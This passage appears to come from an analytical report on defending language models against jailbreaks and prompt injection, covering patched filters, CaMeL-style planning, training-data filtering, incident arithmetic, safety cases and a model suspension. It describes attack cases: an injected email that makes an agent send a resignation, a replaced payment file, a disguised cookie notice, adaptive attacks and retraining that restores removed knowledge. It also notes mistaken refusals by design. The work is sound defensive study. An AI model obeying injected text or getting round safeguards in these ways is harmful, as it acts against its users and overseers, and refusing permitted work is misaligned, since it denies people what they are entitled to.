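New attacks that used the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions of the strategies, which the filter had not seen, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. If both kinds of attack had worked half the time before, the first would now work about 0.2% of the time and the second about 3%. An attacker with an altered version would still need only about 30 attempts on average to succeed, if every attempt had the same chance.

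How many attacks a patch blocked depended on how the developer made it. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that block matching prompts. These worked well against further attacks of the same form, but lost much more of their effect against altered versions than the trained filter did. The number of imitations strongly affected how well the trained filter worked. The developer could thus use one observed attack to protect against many unobserved ones, contrary to the assumption that each patch fixes only one vulnerability. If there are only a few dozen families of attack, a developer might be able to patch them all, even though they contain millions of prompts.

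We cannot infer from six strategies how many families there are. The filter had seen an example of each strategy, so the results do not show how it would handle a seventh. The altered versions reflected what the researchers thought an attacker might try next, whereas a real attacker could test variants against the updated filter until one got through. Peng and colleagues measured the low rate of false refusals on the same collection of real conversations that supplied the harmless training examples, and they suspect that this helped the filter.

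The approach depends on the developer noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has sent it, for instance through a slower check or human review. Detection is easy when attackers share a jailbreak on a public forum, but someone who keeps one private and uses it rarely may never give the developer an example to learn from.

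### Keeping a filter up to date

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied how quickly a filter falls behind new jailbreaks. Its dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains 19,650 harmless requests, taken from real conversations, and 3,900 jailbreaks. The researchers sampled about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and they favoured those that were popular or gaining votes on a given day. These samples contain only 76 different jailbreak texts, which they combined with thousands of harmful questions. Nearly all the other jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites.

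A detector trained on the first month of data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. Nine months later, the unchanged detector missed 5.5% because the jailbreaks in circulation were different. Piet and colleagues explain that after providers trained their models to resist existing jailbreaks, the successful ones changed.

To keep up with new jailbreaks, researchers retrained a detector every week on its own labels. The detector labeled each of the week's prompts as a jailbreak or a harmless request, and the prompts were added to its training data as though every label were correct. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, while the detector wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000. It worked about as well as having people label all the new data.

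The method works only if jailbreaks change gradually. When a new jailbreak resembles last month's, the detector recognises most instances of it and learns its features, which prepares it for the next change. The detector might label a completely new jailbreak harmless, and retraining would then reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second monitor that needs no training. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful question in the prompt with others and checks whether the model answers those too. The monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the detector missed.

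Popular jailbreaks may change gradually even if vulnerabilities are not sparse, because the users of a website may keep sharing a few dozen texts that work without looking for the many others in V. The study also assumes that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. For developers, its results are encouraging about ordinary users who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but they do not cover a determined attacker who writes new ones.

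### Filters built from rules

A developer can also train a filter before anyone has attacked it. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* describes how Anthropic did this with its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter inputs and outputs. Anthropic wrote rules about what its model Claude should and should not answer, then trained the classifiers on artificially generated examples. The rules allow questions about mustard, for instance, but not about mustard gas. Because the rules describe forbidden content rather than particular attacks, a filter trained this way may stop jailbreaks that nobody has used before.

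Anthropic's classifiers will not stop all jailbreaks. Davies reports that his team found several attacks on the classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix them. Mrinank Sharma, who leads safeguards research at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review that the company does not claim the system is bulletproof. In his view, the effort a jailbreak takes is what matters, since enough effort will deter many people.

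In its safety report on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and it similarly wants attackers to need considerable time and effort to find them. OpenAI searched for such jailbreaks automatically, using computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 graphics processor. It planned to continue the search throughout the models' deployment, which suggests that it expected to find more.

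Training against known weaknesses did not improve every result. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training examples on biology where earlier models had refused too little or too much. The score for safe answers to the most dangerous biology requests fell from 0.958 for GPT-5.5 to 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for not refusing harmless ones rose from 0.917 to 0.989. The change made the model more useful to biologists but, without its filters, slightly less safe. Reducing false refusals may therefore mean losing some of the safety that earlier patches had gained.

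### Attackers who respond to the defence

A defence can block every attack on a fixed list and still be vulnerable to new ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues also ran their own tests on agents that operate websites for a user. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise the attack up to ten times in response to feedback. Averaged over 10 defence set-ups for one type of agent and 11 for another, the attacks achieved their goal about 92% of the time.

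That study tested detectors, checks on individual actions and protective instructions, but not the full set of layered defences that large companies use. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how long the same attacker would need against GPT-5.6 or Fable 5.

How much a dense supply of vulnerabilities matters also depends on what each jailbreak unlocks. OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity than about universal ones, because an attack that causes serious harm takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needed its own jailbreak and each worked 90% of the time, an attacker would get through 50 exchanges in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Patching could therefore still make a difference if universal jailbreaks were rare, even if narrow ones were too numerous to patch. This figure holds only if a single failure ends the attempt. An attacker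 who can retry failed steps would almost always get through, so the protection depends on whether failures have consequences, such as the loss of an account.

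## Preventing a class of failure by design or by removing a capability

Patches deal with attacks that someone has already found, but a developer can sometimes rule out a whole class of failure before release without finding each member of V. The developer can either design the surrounding system so that a misled model can do little harm or leave a dangerous ability out of the model.

SQL injection shows what success looks like. Suppose a restaurant guide looks up addresses by pasting whatever name a user types into a database command:

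select street from restaurants where name = 'Zur Post'

CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, points out that a name like Fred's Pizza can cause an error in a database command. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command. An attacker can deliberately type an apostrophe and add their own command after it. A parameterised query prevents this whatever the name contains, and the programmer does not need to know about any particular attack.

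This protects only the queries that programmers write this way. David C recounts that websites suffered a decade of break-ins and data leaks before better defaults made SQL injection rare.

David C argued that a language model has no boundary between data and instructions, even if developers try to detect injected prompts or mark outside material as data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can always trick it into misusing its privileges. He therefore recommends conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do, such as giving a model that reads text from some party no more privileges than that party has. He suggests that if a product cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

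OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a model to search for injections against this agent. The model found an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks. This is still patching, though the patch may come before any outsider finds the same attack.

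Both statements are about whether a model can be tricked. A developer can accept that it can, and still control what happens next.

### A boundary outside the model

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a design called CaMeL that puts the missing boundary into ordinary software. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. In a simple agent, one model reads both the request and the email, so a sentence hidden in the email could make it forward the whole inbox. CaMeL divides the work:

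1. A privileged model reads the user's request but never the email. It writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs this plan and labels every value with its source and with who may read it. It labels the email as untrusted.
3. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
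4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks a policy, such as that the recipient must be trusted. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

Willison proposed the division into two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that an injection could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the system, following the plan, would send the message there. The labels and the policy close this gap.

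If the interpreter works correctly, no text in the email can add a step to the plan. The models may be as easy to trick as before, so V may be no smaller. But if the specification S forbids only tool calls outside the plan, no email belongs to V*, including emails nobody has thought of yet. A parameterised query gives a database the same kind of protection.

Like a parameterised query, CaMeL does not check whether data is true. A parameterised query will store a false name, and CaMeL does not prevent an email from containing the wrong meeting time or misleading a model that has to summarise it. The rest of its protection depends on policies that users have to write and maintain, and Willison worries that people who must approve many actions will start approving everything.

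A badly written plan can also undo the protection. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday jobs and plants prompt injections in the material they read. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so the file's contents determined which tool was called. An attack succeeded when the policies were switched off.

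### What the protection costs

Garby and colleagues ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times. With GPT-5.2 as the model, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without its policies and 18 with them. In the runs with policies, it blocked every attack.

Separating the two models blocks many of these attacks without any policy. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack required a tool call or file that the plan would never contain, such as a payment when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. Policies were needed mainly for the other 47, where the plan already contained a suitable tool and the attacker only had to change its inputs.

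*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar loss of usefulness on the full benchmark. An adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59 but did not block every attack. Both comparisons come from developers of rival systems, who may not have configured CaMeL as well as its inventors would. However, Garby and colleagues cite a third system that lost about as much on a set of workplace chat tasks, completing 15 of 21 without policies and 8 with them. Its developers observed that many of the tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow.

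To recover some of these tasks, Garby and colleagues let the privileged model declare in its plan that it will trust a specific piece of outside data. Their agent completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request, and the agent followed the user's instruction and made that payment. Labels record that the file came from outside, but they can't show whether the request in it is genuine. Without permission to trust the file, the agent blocked the attack but also couldn't make legitimate payments this way.

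Garby and colleagues also found errors in CaMeL's interpreter. For example, when a plan inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted. Unlike a jailbreak, this fault is in a conventional program, so a programmer can find and correct the rule responsible. The researchers wrote a computer-checked proof that their own interpreter is free of errors of this kind. The proof does not protect against a plan that declares too much data trusted.

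### Guarantees for agents that plan ahead

A simpler protection than CaMeL's is to take tools away. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves when this works by comparing an agent with an imaginary reference agent, which has the same plan and the same restrictions but never obeys injected text. Let L be the set of all pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending material to an agent and watching what it does. The agent is relatively secure if

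L(agent) ⊆ L(reference agent)

In other words, injections reveal only what the attacker could have learned from the task itself. Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes it send the calendar does not count as a leak, because a genuine request would have done the same, but it does count if the injection makes the assistant add a password reset code.

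As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, Dongol's "fence" permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. This provably makes every plan relatively secure, whatever the injected text. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing.

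The fence would prevent the assistant from sending Bob's reminder, because the assistant has to read the email first. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, since the reference agent loses the same tool. A monitor that refused every tool call would pass the test, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

Asking the user for approval can let the system still do the task, but the protection depends on what the approval covers. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the system treats this as permission for the next use of the send tool. An injected instruction can use up that permission to send private data before the reply goes out. If the approval covers only the exact message, the injected call cannot send anything else.

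A developer can also check the whole plan before running any of it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) adds this check to CaMeL. For example, a company may require approval from its incident team before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would apply this policy only when the agent reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of possible steps before the agent starts, searches it for a path that breaks the policy, and returns any such path to the privileged model to repair the plan. It sometimes rejects safe plans because it treats every loop as if it might run any number of times.

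These guarantees require the agent to have a plan before it reads anything untrusted. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes. Agents that operate a computer usually work this way, looking at the screen after every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write out in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

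They also remained vulnerable to attacks that work without changing the plan. Most plans for using the web include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. It would be hard to write a policy that forbids such clicks, because a click may log the user in, delete a file or close a window, depending on what is on the screen.

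The guarantee can also disappear when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) argues that a system of agents may not keep to a trusted plan even if each agent does. Franco and Gershenson found a similar problem with groups of provably safe agents.

OpenAI's approach for ChatGPT is less strict. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer expects some customers to lie and therefore limits the refunds any one worker can give. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that does damage, and OpenAI concentrates on the action. When its software detects that the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either asks the user first or blocks the transmission. OpenAI adopted this approach partly because filters usually miss elaborate attacks, such as a plausible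 work email that succeeded in half of the tests against ChatGPT in 2025. The agent can still choose its own steps, but the protection depends on detecting the transmission, so it offers no guarantee like CaMeL's.

Designers can therefore prevent prompt injection as a class when the user's request determines the steps and the important actions have clear rules. The charity administrator's request to block an address found in a server log nearly meets these conditions. An injected line in the log could still lead the system to block the wrong address, but a person could check that one address before the firewall changes.

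### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Controlling a model's tools does not help when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. A developer might instead make sure the model never learns such instructions. Under Wolf and colleagues' theorem, a long enough prompt can bring back a rare behaviour, but the theorem does not apply to a behaviour that is completely absent.

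O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strict filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and cleared almost half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

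The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version that kept the model from comparing the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general abilities did not noticeably decline.

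Unlearning aims for the same result after training. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a method called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text no longer produces the internal activations it used to, while harmless text still does. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when the researchers only asked the models questions. But when they trained the models further, even ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while it did not affect the filtered models.

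One explanation, from earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues quote, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. Further training can remove the wrapper, but it cannot uncover knowledge the model never acquired.

Replacing the knowledge with falsehoods did not help. The researchers had another model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then added the results to the training data. The filtered models' test scores often rose, perhaps because the models still learned from the false papers how such questions usually look.

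### Putting the knowledge back

An attacker can still train a filtered model on the kind of material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models kept most of their resistance, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

This is a large improvement, but the attack was small. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, since the test questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. A well-funded group could pay that, and a different method of attack might need less. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder but not impossible.

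Putting the missing information in the prompt takes much less effort. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract with a question about it, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the text could read it without a model. This is a good answer when the text contains complete instructions, but a weaker one when the reader needs help to understand the text, combine it with other sources or work out why an experiment failed. A capable model may be able to give that help without having seen the topic in training. The models in the study were too small to test this, had not been trained as assistants, and mostly answered multiple-choice questions.

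The provider of a hosted model could make use of the same weakness by keeping the removed knowledge in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users. Biologists could then work with the full information while everyone else used a model that lacked it.

### Skills that cannot be separated

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it does not work for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or other harmful text were sometimes easier to attack. A model may need to see such text in training to recognise what it should refuse, and it can produce an insult without any special knowledge.

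Many dangerous skills are also useful. The dispute over Fable 5 concerns the ability to find flaws in software, which programmers need in order to repair them. A model probably learns this ability from code and technical discussion in general, so there may be no separate set of documents to delete from its training data. Removing enough material to make a model bad at attacking software would probably also make it bad at programming.

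Biology is easier, but borderline cases raise the same problem. Almost half of the flagged documents that the classifier reviewed were acceptable, so a word list alone would remove a lot of ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing test to define dangerous knowledge and did not try to decide where the line should be. A developer would have to decide that before training, and mistakes in either direction would be hard to correct.

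### Models that anyone can download

For open-weight models, removing a capability before release matters most, because the developer cannot control the copies afterwards. Developers currently have no simple and robust way even to produce a corrected version, according to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), because unlearning and further safety training do not withstand attack. A robust repair would probably require retraining the model.

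Zingg and colleagues argue against comparing open models to open-source software, because people can read code but not weights. Advocates of open models often make this comparison because many independent readers can find and fix faults in open-source software. Outside researchers can also find vulnerabilities in an open-weight model, but defenders have no easy way to fix them, and attackers can use the weights to improve their attacks.

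Data filtering is one of the few safeguards that go with every copy of a model. It does not need the user's cooperation, and O'Brien and colleagues found that its effects survive ordinary fine-tuning. In 2025 they put open-weight models only six to twelve months behind the best hosted ones. If that is still right, an ability that hosted models restrict with classifiers this year could appear next year in a downloadable model, which users can run without a classifier.

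Users also have to trust the developer's claim that the data was filtered. Zingg and colleagues explain that even when a developer publishes the data and training code along with the weights, hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training, and a repeat would not produce identical weights. A few poisoned documents among billions can also plant a hidden behaviour. An outsider can more easily test the finished model by training a copy on the missing subject and measuring how quickly it learns. If it learns quickly, that would suggest the model already had the knowledge. Slow learning would be evidence that the knowledge was absent, though another method of attack might still bring it out.

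## What follows if not every incident can be prevented

Restricting a model's tools and filtering its training data rule out different failures, but neither helps much with an assistant that answers open questions about software security, because programmers and attackers need much the same knowledge. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should expect incidents and plan for them. Their first premise, discussed earlier, is that cost, limited access and the unknown coverage of guardrails prevent developers from mapping all of a model's vulnerabilities. The second is that people use language models repeatedly and keep extending them to new tasks.

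The second premise covers how uses expand as well as how many there are. A company may introduce an assistant to translate letters, later let it store information about customers, and then connect it to the payment system. The researchers point out that a model in a later state or another domain may differ significantly from the one the developer started with. Each extension also gives attackers more to exploit.

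### How many failures to expect

If a system fails on average once in a million uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is one in a million. The same formula applies to an attacker who keeps trying. Over a million uses, the chance of a failure is 63%. Over a billion uses, the system will fail about 1,000 times on average, and the chance that it never fails is less than one in 10^400.

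A model would have a 95% chance of getting through a billion uses without a failure if its failure rate were about one in 20 billion. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 60 billion tests without a failure to show this before release.

The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, although the expected total of 1,000 does not. Failures may come in bursts, for instance when somebody posts a jailbreak online and others copy it. If every burst contains 100 failures and the average rate stays the same, a million uses have only a 1% chance of containing any failure. The developer then sees long periods without failures and can easily conclude that the model is safe.

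Repeated use does not make failures inevitable if the failure rate falls fast enough. A system might be used a million times a month, with a failure rate that starts at one in a million and halves every month as the developer patches it. Its expected number of failures would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2, and it would have a 14% chance of never failing. The argument that failures are inevitable must therefore also assume that the rate does not keep falling this fast. This is plausible, since every new tool or data source can raise the rate again. An update can also raise it, as happened when Fable 5.1 lost most of the robustness that Fable 5 had gained.

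### From an unintended output to a serious incident

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues count as an incident any unintended output that reaches a user, whatever its effect and whatever the user's motive. Their examples include hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up, so an assistant that gives the wrong publication date for a novel has caused an incident. Ordinary errors like this are enough to show that not every incident can be prevented, and the conclusion hardly needs an argument about unmapped vulnerabilities. The researchers leave open whether a mistaken refusal also counts. If it did, Fable 5 would cause incidents by design, because its safety margin leads to some mistaken refusals.

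The EU's AI Act uses a much narrower term. A "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. For an unintended output to become a serious incident, somebody must use it, no later safeguard may stop the effect, and the result must be on this list. If q is the probability that all this happens after a failure, the expected number of serious incidents is

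n · p · q

At one failure per million uses, a billion uses produce 1,000 failures. If the probability q that a failure causes a serious incident is 1%, the expected number of serious incidents is ten. If q is one in 100,000, the chance of even one is only about 1%. The 2024 paper does not estimate q, so its argument does not establish that developers must expect serious incidents.

The value of q depends heavily on what people use the system for. It is close to zero when a system gives the wrong date for a novel. It could be high when a medical practice's assistant gives one patient details from another's file, because this may breach data protection law even if nobody is physically harmed. Attackers also raise q, since they look for outputs they can use.

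The Act imposes duties before and after an incident. Article 15(5) requires protection against adversarial attacks, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues count at least 20 duties in the Act that concern security, safety or robustness. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

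A developer that has to report incidents needs a way to notice and investigate them. The duty to report does not imply that incidents are unavoidable. Airlines, for example, have to report crashes that they are expected to prevent. In 2024 the researchers considered it unclear whether repeated near misses, where a later safeguard prevented the harm each time, could count as proof of poor risk management.

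### Layers that fail together

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues compare a system's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. An attack succeeds only if it passes through a hole in every slice. They distinguish five layers: the interface through which a user submits a prompt, checks on the input, the model's training, checks on the output, and measures that limit harm after the output arrives.

Real systems probably lie somewhere between layers that fail independently and layers that all fail on the same inputs. Let c be the share of attacks that defeat every layer because of a weakness the layers have in common, such as similar training data. On all other attacks, let each of k layers fail independently with probability m. Together they miss

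c + (1 − c) · m^k

If 1% of attacks get past every layer (c = 1%), a layer that misses 10% of all attacks must miss about 9.1% of the rest (m). Three such layers together miss 1.07% of attacks, more than ten times the 0.1% that three independent layers would miss. A fourth lowers this only to 1.01%, and no number of such layers can bring it below 1%. An attacker who learns which attacks are in that 1% can use only those.

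A developer who wants to lower c needs layers that work in different ways. Filters on the input and output may both misjudge a cleverly worded request. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, limits the damage a harmful script can do no matter how the request was worded. Sandboxes have their own faults, but these have little to do with the wording of prompts.

### The value of prevention and of quick patches

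This arithmetic does not apply to failures that the design makes impossible. For example, a correctly written parameterised query will still treat a name as data, not as part of a command, after a billion uses. Developers can therefore rule out some classes of failure and expect incidents from the rest.

Prevention is worthwhile even when it is incomplete. If a model is used a billion times a year, lowering its failure rate from one in a million to one in ten million reduces the expected failures from 1,000 to 100. If the developer's staff can investigate 200 cases a year, they could then examine every failure instead of only a fifth of them.

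The harm from a bypass depends on what it lets attackers do and how long it works. If attackers find 12 bypasses a year and each stays open for five days, users of the system are exposed for 60 days, provided the periods do not overlap. If the developer patches each one in a day, the exposure falls to 12 days. Halving the number of bypasses as well would reduce it to six.

Exposure begins when an attacker first has a bypass, which may be long before the developer hears of it. If there are twelve bypasses a year and attackers use each one for ten days before anyone reports it, patching in one day instead of five reduces total exposure only from 180 days a year to 132. At that point, the developer gains more from learning about bypasses sooner than from patching them faster.

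Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for jailbreaks, so he has experience of the problem and a stake in it.

Counting exposed days gives every bypass the same weight. One day with a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could be worse than a year with a trick for getting a model to write insults, so a developer also has to decide which bypass to fix first.

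### Assurance cases that change

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues conclude that developers need a sixth layer, which manages the other five over time. They build it around assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system has some property. Each case contains a main claim, narrower claims that support it, and evidence for each narrower claim. It also records defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false.

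One of their two examples concerns coding tools, such as one that translates programs from Python to C. The main claim is that the system withstands adversarial attacks. Narrower claims cover the programming languages it supports and the tasks it performs. The evidence includes tests of whether a translated program behaves like the original, and automated checks for common flaws such as SQL injection. One defeater is that an attacker may present complicated cases that the guardrails do not fully cover. If somebody finds such a case, the developer has to add a guardrail or narrow the claim.

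The other example concerns ordinary language, where it is harder to test whether an output is correct. The developer might use a filter that rejects prompts to which a language model assigns a very low probability, which would catch many meaningless attack strings. A jailbreak in fluent prose would show that this filter is not enough. If no one but the model's developer can repair the weakness, the company using the model can restrict what the system accepts until a better fix is available.

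With such a case, a developer can see which claims an incident has undermined and which still hold. But if the case's owner may revise it after every failure, the main claim can be kept however many incidents occur. The claim must therefore specify how much harm is acceptable, so that a bad enough record would refute it. Both examples are sketches, and the paper does not test whether companies that use assurance cases have fewer or less serious incidents.

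### A safety case with a limit on risk

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skills to cause the harm. Once a model has those skills, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards keep people from using the skills to cause harm.

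*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer assumes that people will find jailbreaks and argues that it can still keep the expected harm below a threshold T.

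Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, a group whose job is to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate test measures the delay caused by account bans, which the developer adds to the recorded time.

An "uplift model" converts these delays into risk. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

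where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Safeguards do not change what a novice can achieve with a given number of answers, but they delay it. If r requests would take r/Q days without safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time needed for evasion. The uplift is the difference between R with the protected model and R with no model at all.

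Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice's attempt has a 2% chance of success once a model has answered 200 requests, and no chance before that. At ten requests a day, this takes 20 days, and evading the safeguards adds another 100. If 50 people try each year, and 80% of them would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 120, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 0.8 to 0.05 a year. They have this effect even though they can be evaded, because most people give up.

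After release, the red team continues to search for jailbreaks. The developer also pays outsiders for jailbreaks and buys any on black markets that a novice could afford. Every 24 hours, it retrains its filters on the jailbreaks found. If the estimated risk is heading towards T, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check whether it was short enough. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and the safeguards have no effect from then on. The risk exceeds the threshold only three months later, because a novice needs months to complete an attempt. The three-month figure comes from example settings, not data about real attackers.

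The same reasoning fails for harms that take hours or need only a few requests. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast threats as an open question. They also call their risk model a toy model, with highly uncertain parameters that come mostly from expert judgement. The calculation covers only novices, so the developer needs a separate argument that the language model does not raise the risk from skilled groups.

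### Corrections after release

The safety case relies on the developer being able and willing to restrict a released model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe what this takes. They expect some dangers to appear only after release. Testers may overlook a risk, the model may interact with other systems in ways no test reproduced, or users may find a method that makes it more capable. They group the possible responses into five types:

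| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain accounts, or admit only approved ones |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
| Limit capabilities | Filter outputs, or shorten the context window |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or remove tools |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model from the market |

In one hypothetical case, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical, and some people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. It can act quickly because it already has a plan for this kind of case and knows which customers to exempt.

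O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that a developer decide before release what would trigger a correction, who may order it, and what customers can use instead. The developer then has to monitor the model, carry out the correction when necessary, and review what went wrong before restoring service.

Withdrawal becomes harder as more people depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many dependent users. A hospital that relies on a model may suffer more from a sudden shutdown than from the fault that caused it. A company that withdraws its model may also lose customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien, Ee and Williams therefore suggest that regulation or industry standards may be needed to give companies a reason to withdraw a model. None of the corrections they describe work for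 open-weight models, which the developer no longer controls.

### Fable 5 in June 2026

The suspension of Fable 5 involved several of these corrections, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether any of them was necessary. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain "information that could be used in cyberattacks". According to David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch the model or withdraw it, and he declined.

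On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In O'Brien, Ee and Williams's terms, the government ordered a restriction on users, which in practice became a shutdown. Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and a script Willison was running lost access at 9:59 p.m. (Willison 2026). A developer can evidently withdraw a hosted model within hours.

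Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. The company argued that a standard of withdrawing models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This follows if Anthropic is right that full robustness is probably impossible, because every model would then have some jailbreak to report.

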